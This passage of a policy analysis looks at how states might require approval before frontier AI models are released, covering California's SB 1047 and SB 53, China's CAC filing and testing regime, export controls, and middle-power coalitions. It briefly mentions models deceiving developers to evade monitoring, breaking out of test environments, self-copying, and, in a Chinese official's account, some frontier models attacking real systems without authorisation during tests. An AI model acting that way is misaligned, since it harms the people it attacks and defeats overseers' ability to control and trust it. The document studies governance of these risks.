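A developer is therefore unlikely to move abroad suddenly, but a gradual move is easier to imagine. It could expand a laboratory in London or Zurich, train a new model there from the start, and keep its American office for sales. Founders who expect strict rules could also start their companies abroad. Either would take years, which gives the government time to respond, but officials might find it hard to forbid ordinary foreign investment before anyone had broken a rule.

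A host state may try to apply its rules to a company that has already left, as China did with Manus, which makes AI agents. Manus's Chinese founders moved the business to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's commerce ministry then began examining whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules. Manus built its product on other companies' models, so it had far less to move than OpenAI would.

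### California's attempt to regulate its own developers

California is a useful test of whether developers leave a host over safety rules, because it should be the first they leave. It hosts most of the leading American developers but has few of a nation's powers. It cannot restrict exports or control who enters the country, and a company can move to Texas without losing its chips, investors or American customers.

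In 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener proposed Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor each year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, so the bill did not require government approval before release, but the state's attorney general could have sued a developer that misjudged it.

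OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned Wiener in August 2024 that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener answered that it applied to any company doing business in the state, so moving its headquarters would not exempt OpenAI. Anthropic, which had asked for changes and got many of them, wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering whether they were used in risky settings. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so fear of losing them may well have influenced him.

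Newsom signed a narrower law exactly a year later. Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation. Anthropic earned about that much every eleven minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The law does not let any California official block or delay a model's release.

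The developers stayed in California, where lawyers and election spending cost them much less than moving would have. Anthropic had endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it, and the leading companies published frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework called for, which OpenAI denied. The AI company xAI sued California over a separate law on disclosing training data. A political fund backed by investors and an OpenAI co-founder raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured lighter regulation.

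A reported threat to leave tested California's power in September 2025, when the Wall Street Journal wrote that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of the state if officials blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. It needed the attorney general's cooperation because a charity controlled the company and California supervised the charity's assets. In October the attorney general agreed not to oppose the restructuring, and OpenAI promised, among other things, to stay in California.

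SpaceX, which now owns xAI, moved its headquarters from California to Texas. Musk announced the move in July 2024 and blamed a state law about how schools handle pupils' gender identity. The following month, he supported Senate Bill 1047, California's AI safety bill. The clearest departure therefore had nothing to do with AI safety, but it shows that a large technology company can change states when its owner wants to.

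None of this proves that developers would stay if California required approval. Senate Bill 53 requires documents that the companies mostly produced already, while a 30-day wait could cost one of them $2 billion per model. But Wiener's answer to Kwon would still apply. A developer that moved to Texas would also have to give up its Californian customers to avoid the rule, and few companies could serve the American market without its largest state.

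### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government is a bigger obstacle to a Californian approval rule than relocation. Congress can override state law, and Republican leaders have repeatedly tried to get it to do so. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Cooper and colleagues noted that the June 2026 order did not address preemption of state law.

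The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have written California's law and similar ones in New York and Illinois into federal law, and in return stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan said that Mythos's hacking abilities persuaded her to join him, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation.

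The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the federal proposal defined a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws by not requiring actual harm. But the definition left out cases where a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, which the state laws include. The proposal also met resistance on the right. The Washington Examiner reported that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called overriding state law a "non-starter".

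In September, Senate negotiators still wanted to override state laws. By December the politics had changed, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would displace stronger state rules. Jacobs described hers as "a floor – not a ceiling". If Congress passed a bill on those terms, California could add an approval requirement. Developers would probably argue in court that the requirement placed an unfair burden on trade between states, and a later Congress could still take away California's power to impose it.

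## China's approval of AI services before public release

China already requires approval for AI services. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and get a filing number from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The CAC has used this power to hold back both Chinese and foreign products. But the assessment mainly examines political content, data and consumer protection, and a company can pass without arguing that its model is too weak or too well guarded to help someone build a weapon.

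### Who must file

Seven government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, available in English from AGORA, in July 2023. The regulation covers services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization", in CYRILLA's translation. In practice this includes nearly every general-purpose chatbot.

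In Chinese law, a filing is supposed to be lighter than a licence. The filing that Article 17 mentions comes from a 2022 rule on algorithms, which gives companies ten working days after launch to submit their details. But for generative AI, the CAC created a stricter procedure that companies must complete before launch. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, calls the security assessment a pivotal step in bringing these products to market. The CAC can suspend a service that breaks the rules, so few companies would risk launching a major chatbot without a filing number.

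### From application to filing number

A company first tests its own model or hires an outside assessor. It sends the results to the CAC office in its province, along with details of its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model with questions. They then pass the application to the national office, which makes the final decision, issues the number and adds the service to a public register.

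An app that only calls a model with an existing filing goes through a shorter procedure at the local office. Every app must show users which model it uses and that model's number.

According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), companies had completed filings for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, and local offices had registered another 955 apps and features. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) put the totals two months earlier at 1,112 and 731. The national office was therefore clearing about two services a day. Some of the work is concentrated in a few local offices. TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026) reported that Shanghai's list alone had reached 211 services by early August.

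These figures do not show how long companies wait, because the register omits application dates and failed applications. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time and that officials had not clearly explained why. The company asked its peers what to change and passed on the second attempt, but the whole process took months.

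The CAC also appears to approve services more often than individual models. Chinese developers update their models frequently, but only one existing filing changed in September and October 2026, so most new versions probably reach the public under an old filing number.

### Ernie Bot's wait in 2023

Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. At first only invited testers and some business customers could use it. Baidu opened it to the public on 31 August, just over two weeks after the new rules took effect. Several other Chinese developers received clearance at about the same time.

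The wait lasted 168 days, nearly the whole six-month commercial life of the model in the earlier example. Part of the wait was due to Baidu, which was still improving the product and released a stronger underlying model in June. But the company already had a working chatbot and a large waiting list, and it opened the service as soon as it was approved. Launching abroad first would not have avoided the delay, since Baidu's customers, staff and main business were in China.

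### Apple Intelligence and a foreign company's wait

Apple's wait was much longer. Apple Intelligence reached American iPhones in October 2024. It passes some requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China, so Apple needed a different model there. That November, a Chinese official told the Financial Times that foreign companies faced a long and difficult process unless they worked with a local partner. In February 2025, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple would use his company's models.

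That June, the Financial Times reported that the application had stalled at the CAC because of the trade dispute between Washington and Beijing. Approval came in July 2026, with Baidu and Alibaba as Apple's reported partners, according to Tate's *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (2026). This was 21 months after the American launch. Tate's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (2026) reported that Apple Intelligence was still unavailable in mainland China in mid-October, when officials cleared Alibaba's models for use in it. Tim Cook announced the approval in Shanghai the next day, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). By 9 November the filing also covered iPads and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

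China was acting here as a market state, and it delayed only the Chinese launch. But China got Apple to build the product around Chinese companies' models, and Apple has not campaigned against the Chinese rules as it has against the EU's Digital Markets Act. Greater China supplied about 15% of Apple's revenue in 2025, and rival phone makers there already offered AI assistants. Using Alibaba's models was also a smaller concession for Apple than opening the iPhone's functions to every competitor would have been.

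The case is a poor guide to how OpenAI or Anthropic would respond. Neither offers its models in China, so Beijing cannot threaten them with the loss of Chinese customers. If trade politics caused the long wait, companies also have less reason to believe that Chinese regulators will approve a model because it tests well.

### Questions and pass marks

Companies test their models against a standard written by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system or split the country, and nine concern discrimination. The others include theft of trade secrets, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced this document in November 2025 and kept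 its general approach.

The 2024 standard sets these minimum samples and pass marks:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
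| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The company writes the test questions itself. It needs at least 2,000, including at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others. These minimums add up to 850 questions on politics and discrimination and 280 on everything else. A company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all, because under the last row of the table the chatbot must answer questions on topics that include the country's political system, history and culture.

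A 90% pass mark allows 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. That may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate replies, but not for working instructions to make a pathogen. A random sample of 1,000 questions also can't support a claim like the one-in-ten-million yearly limit in Buhl and colleagues' example. Even if every answer were acceptable, the true failure rate could be as high as about three in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level.

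The Chinese tests also cover what a model writes in reply to a question. They do not measure whether an agent can break out of a test environment or hide its actions from its developer. Under the 2024 standard, companies should pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make weapons, but the standard includes no test for any of these. A developer could pass every test in the table with a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos.

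### Newer standards on catastrophic risk

Chinese officials have begun to treat these dangers more seriously. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the committee wrote in September under the CAC's guidance, warns that models are beginning to improve themselves and could develop faster than humans can control. It also covers automated cyberattacks and includes a method for grading risks and a separate framework for agents. The same month, Wagner and Lindblad reported in the newsletter *AI Safety in China* that the CAC had drawn attention to loss of control and to AI's biological risks. But the framework is guidance, and developers can get a filing number without satisfying it.

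The binding changes have been more modest. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks and strengthening supervision but doesn't set a test for any model. New rules on AI companions ban virtual partners for children, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Providers must also carry out a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, or once a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to an analysis from the University of Cologne. A release rule for frontier models could use similar triggers to keep new versions from being launched under old approvals.

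China's tests for catastrophic risk are still unfinished. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a state-led benchmark for large models that addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), an official at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research institute, wrote that China still needed better ways to evaluate research and internal testing, dangerous autonomous abilities, and models already in use. Her institute had found that, under certain test conditions, some frontier models attacked real systems without authorisation. She called for independent testing of highly autonomous models before release and new tests after major updates.

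Chinese legislation may eventually require approval before public release. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) summarised news reports that officials were planning standards for the whole life of an AI system and a law on key AI applications. The reports gave no timetable.

### Research, foreign customers and open weights

The 2023 rules exempt research and development, and products that companies or institutions use but don't offer to the Chinese public. Alibaba could therefore use an unreleased model to write the code for its successor without a filing. Draft rules on ethics review, published in August 2025, would extend to research by requiring outside experts to examine work on some highly autonomous systems. A check on internal use would have fit more naturally in those draft rules than in the CAC's procedure for public services.

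A service offered only abroad is also exempt from the assessment. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, offers the companion app Talkie abroad and Xingye in China. Xingye needs a filing because the public in China can use it. The Chinese government could also order MiniMax to withhold Talkie, but the 2023 rules give the CAC no routine way to review it.

Open weights are a larger gap, because most leading Chinese developers publish them. A developer needs a filing to run a chatbot on a model, but publishing that model's weights does not clearly count as providing a service to the Chinese public. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the model's safeguards, so a state that requires approval only for the chatbot may be checking the safer version of the model.

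DeepSeek has begun to fill this gap with a rule of its own. Its policy of 3 December 2026, described by Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company tests every model it plans to publish without the safeguards it uses on its own servers. It then compares the model with others:

- At the first level, the model is weaker than the best open model in that area of risk, and DeepSeek can publish it after the normal tests.
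- At the second, it matches or beats the best open model but is behind the frontier. DeepSeek must do further analysis, and an internal ethics committee of at least seven people must approve publication.
- At the third, it is at or beyond the frontier. DeepSeek must also document an adequate safety margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines.

The third level is closer to a safety case than anything in the CAC's assessment. But an internal DeepSeek committee makes the decision, with outside experts joining when needed. Another weakness is the comparison with other models, since each time a rival publishes a stronger open model, DeepSeek's next one becomes more likely to fall into the first level, even if its dangerous abilities have not changed.

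### Export controls on leading models

Beijing considered restricting leading models in 2026, mainly to protect national security and keep control of valuable technology. That summer, officials discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). American models such as Mythos had increased the officials' concern.

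A narrower proposal followed on 16 October. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted technology exports. Companies had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately, before the list was final. Registration applies when the technology is sold or licensed to a foreign recipient, and when a foreign buyer takes over the company that owns it. The takeover rule could cover future deals like Meta's purchase of Manus.

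*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster, the thresholds for large models in China's draft export rules include more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training (the same number as in California's law), more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The draft would ban the export of any model trained on what China classifies as "core data". *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that it would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict AI tools that help find software flaws.

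The ministry left access through apps, websites and programming interfaces out of China's draft. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position on Fable 5 in June. The draft would not let officials shut off a Chinese chatbot in Brazil, although they could still give its developer an informal order. A foreign company would need a licence to run a restricted model on its own servers. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the change concerned transfers of the underlying technology, because DeepSeek was already available abroad.

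Open publication would get an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as nearly immediate. DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies to complete the registration. Under the ministry's notice, companies need only provide information such as the recipient, the intended use and the price, and the notice gives no grounds for refusal. For now this looks more like notification than approval, although the state-linked account said the two companies had "obtained" the right to publish models openly and license them overseas, which sounds like official permission. Officials could turn the registration into a real check on open weights by stopping some applications, without building a new system.

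### Whether either host would hold back its own developers

China and the United States have each restrained their own AI companies without waiting for the other to do the same. China kept Ernie Bot from the public when its developers were clearly behind OpenAI, and the United States delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days and shut down Fable 5 for longer. These cases count against a common objection to pre-approval, that neither government would restrain its own companies while the other raced ahead.

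These governments were acting on dangers they already cared about. Beijing wanted control over political speech, and Washington worried about hacking and foreign spies. That doesn't mean either would accept a six-month delay over a disputed risk of losing control of a model. Competition has also influenced the Chinese rules. An April 2023 draft covered research and would have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data, but the final version exempted research and weakened the accuracy requirement. The automatic licence for open models suggests a similar reluctance to slow developers.

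Still, delaying a public release sets a country back less in a technological race than the objection implies. The developer loses sales and user feedback, but it can keep training better models and using them internally while it waits, as Baidu did. Each government would find it harder to commit to a limit on training or internal deployment. China has no such limit, and the American bills that would create one have not passed.

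The United States and China have started to discuss AI safety, but have not publicly agreed on conditions for releasing a model. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said that AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement mentioned this.

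A shared approval rule would be easier to monitor than a shared limit on training, because each side could see when the other's companies released a model. Checking whether the other side's officials had examined the model properly would be much harder. The governments could exchange safety cases, but a detailed case for a model that is good at hacking would also show a rival what the model can do and where its safeguards are weakest. They would probably have to start with something less sensitive, such as a common list of tests or a minimum waiting period.

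## What states without a leading developer can do together

Other countries can act even if the United States and China never agree on a release rule. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together produce more than a quarter of the world's output. Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies make machines and chips that American developers depend on. Britain also has Google DeepMind's headquarters and an experienced government team that tests models. Together, these countries might obtain safety evidence that none of them could demand alone.

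### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed plan for pooling markets. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, after checking that they regulate AI to an agreed standard. Members would ban AI products from uncertified countries, as well as goods made using those countries' AI, and could also stop selling AI chips to those countries.

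If the standard required each country's regulator to accept a safety case before any frontier model was released, OpenAI could sell to member states only if the United States had such a rule. A better safety case would not give OpenAI access to those markets without that rule, so the company would have a reason to lobby Congress for an approval law. If Congress passed one, the American regulator could block a model's release worldwide, which the member states could not do themselves.

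Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence that the standard could require. Developers would need the first for each large model, for example any trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the number in California's law. Companies that train such models would need the second, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third. Data centre operators could not rent computers to an unlicensed developer. National regulators would carry out the inspections, so a company's secrets would mostly stay in its own country.

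International rules are often weak because each country would rather let others punish violators. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement of the import ban a condition of certification. If Japan let in an uncertified model, Japanese AI companies could lose access to other members' markets. But if a few key markets left, others could follow in a cascade.

The plan borrows from the international bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering. The share of countries complying with the anti-money-laundering body's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But the United States helped build all three systems, and few banks can do without access to dollars. In AI, the United States might be the country that fails certification, so these precedents are weak evidence of how a system would work if it started without the largest market.

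A full import ban would also hurt the members. American models help write the software in phones, cars and medical devices, including many made in member states. So a coalition would probably have to limit the ban to direct use of uncertified models.

### How much a larger market adds

The bloc could also skip certification and require approval for each model, as the EU might do alone. In the earlier example, a model earns $12 billion over a six-month life. Suppose the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada supply 25% of that. This share is probably too high for Anthropic, since they would then supply three-quarters of its revenue from outside the United States.

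| Markets with the approval rule | Share of profit | Most a developer would pay to comply, with a three-month wait | Longest worldwide delay they could force |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small country | 2% | $0.12 billion | Less than 4 days |
| The EU | 15% | $0.9 billion | About 4 weeks |
| The five-member bloc | 25% | $1.5 billion | About 6½ weeks |
| Every country except the United States | 33% | $2.0 billion | About 2 months |

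Acting together helps small members most. A developer could leave Canada over a costly rule, but not if that meant leaving Germany and Japan too. Developers could also use one safety case for all five markets, which would remove much of the cost of complying with each separately.

If the bloc allowed a staggered launch, the developer would still choose one. With a three-month wait, the developer would earn $4.5 billion more by releasing the model elsewhere first than by holding it back everywhere.

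The delays in the last column assume that the bloc permanently refuses any model already on sale elsewhere. With a 30-day review, the developer would earn $10 billion by waiting worldwide and $9 billion by abandoning the bloc, so it should wait. This comparison is the best evidence that other countries could, in principle, obtain a short worldwide hold. But the developer would have to believe that the bloc would really refuse the model permanently.

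The American government could also prevent the review. An order like the one Anthropic received in June could stop a developer from showing a model to the bloc's officials, who would then have to keep the model out or waive their rule.

### Keeping a coalition together

All five members would need new legislation, and they would start from very different laws. As Schwab and colleagues explain, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions. Japan has 25 provisions on general-purpose AI, none of them in binding law. Britain has twelve binding provisions, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the company that built the model. Canada has put aside comprehensive AI legislation in favour of targeted laws and its own computing capacity,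 according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*.

The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI propose a more drastic treaty in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*. The paper is addressed to middle powers, meaning countries with economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier developer. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and imports of AI services from non-members. If a country continued with dangerous research, they would raise the penalties together, up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence.

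The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of the world's population. The five-member bloc meets the output threshold but has only about 9% of the world's people, so it would need India or several other populous countries to join.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht says the two organisations are honest about what such pressure would require, but calls their plan "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps". Any member could gain a great deal by defecting. For example, Washington could offer South Korea lower tariffs and early access to new models, which would give Korean companies those models weeks before their Japanese rivals.

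An approval rule requires much less of its members than this treaty, so they would have less reason to defect. Leicht also objects more broadly that rules aimed at foreign technology companies worked best while few politicians noticed them. The US administration now watches for such rules and threatens retaliation. Even so, Leicht considers the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice effective, and mainly doubts that Europe could enforce it if it became burdensome.

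### Lithography machines, chips and memory

Countries that supply the AI industry could threaten to withhold something developers need. According to TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC prints the circuits on these chips with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

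In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested how much power ASML gives the Netherlands by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about talks over sales of an older type of ASML machine to China. The United States wanted the Dutch to restrict these sales, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023.

The Dutch seemed at first to have bargained well. The United States restricted its equipment makers in October 2022, partly to win Dutch support. Dutch controls did not follow until June 2023, and licences issued in September 2023 let ASML keep shipping some machines into January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

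But the Dutch and American governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences after the Americans complained about the surge in shipments. In October 2023 the United States also claimed authority over some less advanced machines that ASML makes in the Netherlands, because they contain American technology. The Dutch matched the American rule in September 2024.

American officials told Dylan that they could have claimed this authority sooner but held back mainly to preserve their alliances. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. Officials from the stronger side may play down the pressure they felt, but their account fits the outcome. It also suggests that the Dutch would have less protection from an administration that cared less about alliances.

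ASML itself depends on the United States. A subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its most advanced machines, and ASML has a large research site in Connecticut. If the Dutch stopped deliveries, the Americans could stop supplying parts. Dylan concludes that a country can use such leverage only if the leading power has no easy substitute and would lose more than the country making the threat, and if that country could survive retaliation.

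Several suppliers acting together would be harder to replace than one. In *The Future's Not Set*, written after the June shutdown, the commentator guywj proposed pooling ASML's machines, Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. A coalition might cope better with retaliation than the Netherlands could alone, but guywj concedes that the United States might break it up by pressuring members one at a time. South Korea hosts American troops and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter China, so neither could easily risk a serious dispute with Washington over the release of a model.

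Supply threats also work too slowly to affect a decision about a particular release. If ASML stopped shipping machines tomorrow, OpenAI's existing chips would keep running, and a model due next month would still come out on time. A shortage would appear later, when chipmakers needed machines for new factories. ASML could disrupt chip production sooner by withdrawing the engineers who maintain its machines, but that would hurt TSMC's factories in Taiwan first.

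No supplier state is known to have used this kind of leverage to demand safety evidence. The Dutch controls were meant to slow China's chipmaking, and guywj's coalition would bargain for access to American models. Providing a safety case would be a much smaller concession for the United States than sharing its best models or stopping their development. A coalition that held together might therefore obtain one, but only if its members wanted it more than anything else they could get with the same threat.

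### Data centres outside the United States

A country with large data centres could act more directly by forbidding operators in its territory to run a frontier model until officials accept a safety case. This would require only a national law, and inspectors could check compliance on site.

The developer could move the model to servers in another country, so the rule would be strongest when computing capacity was scarce. Even then, the capacity planned for Britain by 2030 is only about 3% of the world total, and other host countries have less. A government could interrupt a local training run, but the developer could copy the partly trained model abroad and resume training there.

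Host countries also depend on American consent, because export law lets the US government block their chip purchases. The United Arab Emirates needed American licences to import chips for its data centres. One of these, for the Stargate project, was under construction in Abu Dhabi in November 2025 (Chatham House, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, 2026). A host that shut out American developers could lose its supply of new chips and, with it, the reason companies built there.

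### What Britain could order Google DeepMind to do

Because Google DeepMind is based in London, Parliament could regulate its work as well as its sales. A law could require DeepMind to get a safety case accepted before its London staff finished a model, used it internally or sent it abroad. Directors who ignored the law could face prosecution in Britain. No such law exists, although the Export Control Act 2002 already lets ministers restrict transfers of sensitive technology abroad, including electronic transfers.

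Google could respond to a British order by moving the work to California, where it has other AI researchers. Copies of the weights are probably already on servers outside Britain. The order's effect would therefore depend on how much of the model the London team had built. If only that team understood an important part of it, Google might prefer to wait for approval. Google would probably avoid such dependence with its next model, so later British orders could well be less effective.

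The order would also apply to only one of the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic could release their models while Google waited, and Google would point this out to ministers. Britain wants American investment, and its government is careful about relations with Washington. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reported that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said in April 2026 that working with other middle powers should not be seen as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States.

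Britain might get more from its position by asking for information than by seeking a veto. It could require DeepMind's British directors to describe how London staff use unreleased models and to report the results of their safety tests. Google would have much less reason to move a laboratory over a reporting duty than over a veto. The reports would cover internal deployment, which officials in a market state rarely see, but they would not delay a release.

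### What France could ask of Mistral

EU law is the main obstacle to a French approval law, since Mistral could not easily escape a French order. The AI Act is meant to give developers one set of rules across the EU, and it gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The EU's Court of Justice might therefore rule against a French approval law, unless France could justify it on national security grounds. According to Schwab and colleagues, France has no binding AI law of its own for general-purpose models.

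France could still ask Mistral to write a safety case, or require one as a condition of public contracts. This would be particularly useful before Mistral published a model's weights. The direct safety gain might be small while Mistral remained below the frontier, but French officials would learn how to review a safety case, how long a review takes and which evidence is missing. They could share what they learned with governments preparing for more dangerous models.

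France has little reason to burden Mistral with an approval requirement while its American competitors face no similar rule. France would be more likely to act as part of the EU, where the same requirement would apply to OpenAI and Google.

### Testing without a statute

Britain's AI Security Institute has shown how much a government can achieve by agreement. It tested Claude Mythos months before the EU could. ARY News reported that many countries wanted to learn from its work. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) credits it with giving Britain "international standing that capital cannot buy".

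Developers have reasons to cooperate with the institute. Its staff can find weaknesses a company has missed, and customers may trust a government's tests more than the company's own. An institute that could ban a model might get less cooperation, because developers would have reason to show it only what the law required.

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a safety institute or an equivalent body, and none of these institutes has enforcement powers. They could divide the testing among themselves. For example, British staff could test for hacking skills while Japanese staff check behaviour in Japanese. Developers would probably prefer one joint test to eleven separate requests. The institutes could also publish the names of companies that refused testing or allowed too little time for it.

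A bad result might persuade a developer to delay a model everywhere, which a market state usually cannot force it to do. But the developer would still make the decision, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The host state can also end the arrangement, as happened when the institute lost access in June.

### Public buyers, banks and insurers

Governments can attach conditions to the use of a model without regulating its developer. A health ministry could refuse to buy a new model until a testing institute had accepted its safety case. Several countries could adopt the same condition, each starting with its own contracts while its parliament debated a wider law. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that middle powers focus on critical and regulated uses, where security and control matter more than price.

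Financial regulators could do something similar for banks. Schwab and colleagues found that guidance for the financial sector contained an unusually large share of the provisions that regulators could act on. These regulators already supervise banks and have systems for reporting serious incidents. A regulator could tell banks not to give a model access to customers' accounts until officials had accepted a safety case for that use.

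Suppose public bodies and regulated companies supply a third of the bloc's 25% share of profit. If they waited three months, the developer would lose about $0.5 billion of the $12 billion it expected. That sum could pay for a very thorough safety case, but losing it would not persuade the developer to delay sales to everyone else.

Governments could also require companies that use AI to insure against losses from it, and insurers could ask for a safety case before covering them. This would suit risks to the insured company, such as an AI agent deleting a bank's records. It would do much less to stop a criminal from using the same model to attack a hospital, because the bank's insurer would not pay for that damage.

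The United States might call a purchasing condition a trade barrier. Governments could answer that complaint more easily if they applied the same condition to Mistral and to Chinese developers.

### Building a frontier developer

Some proposals would turn middle powers into host states. The Paris Peace Forum's *A blueprint for multinational advanced AI development* argues that they could build competitive frontier models by pooling computers, researchers and data. It cites more than €20 billion of planned European computing capacity, and says 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) compares such cooperation to Europe's creation of Airbus in the 1970s to compete with Boeing.

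A joint developer would give its member states host-state power over the developer's models, but not over OpenAI's. Its main value for pre-approval might be as a substitute for American models, because a bloc could refuse one with much less harm to its own businesses if they had another of similar quality.

Cost is the main obstacle to building a frontier laboratory together. Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest more than $700 billion in capital in 2026, much of it for AI. According to guywj, Leicht has put the price of a frontier laboratory outside the United States at $500 billion. guywj would prefer that states pool their supply-chain leverage first because it is cheaper.

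Allies could instead join an American project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of governments and companies that would get the most advanced chips first, and perhaps eventually all of them. Members could ask for safety evidence from inside the project, but they would still need American agreement to hold back a model.

### What a coalition would ask for

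Much of the debate among middle powers in 2026 has been about getting access to frontier models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) recounts that Anthropic extended Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before Washington cut them off. It recommends that countries find a place in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off again. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends that middle powers concentrate on adopting AI well in government and business.

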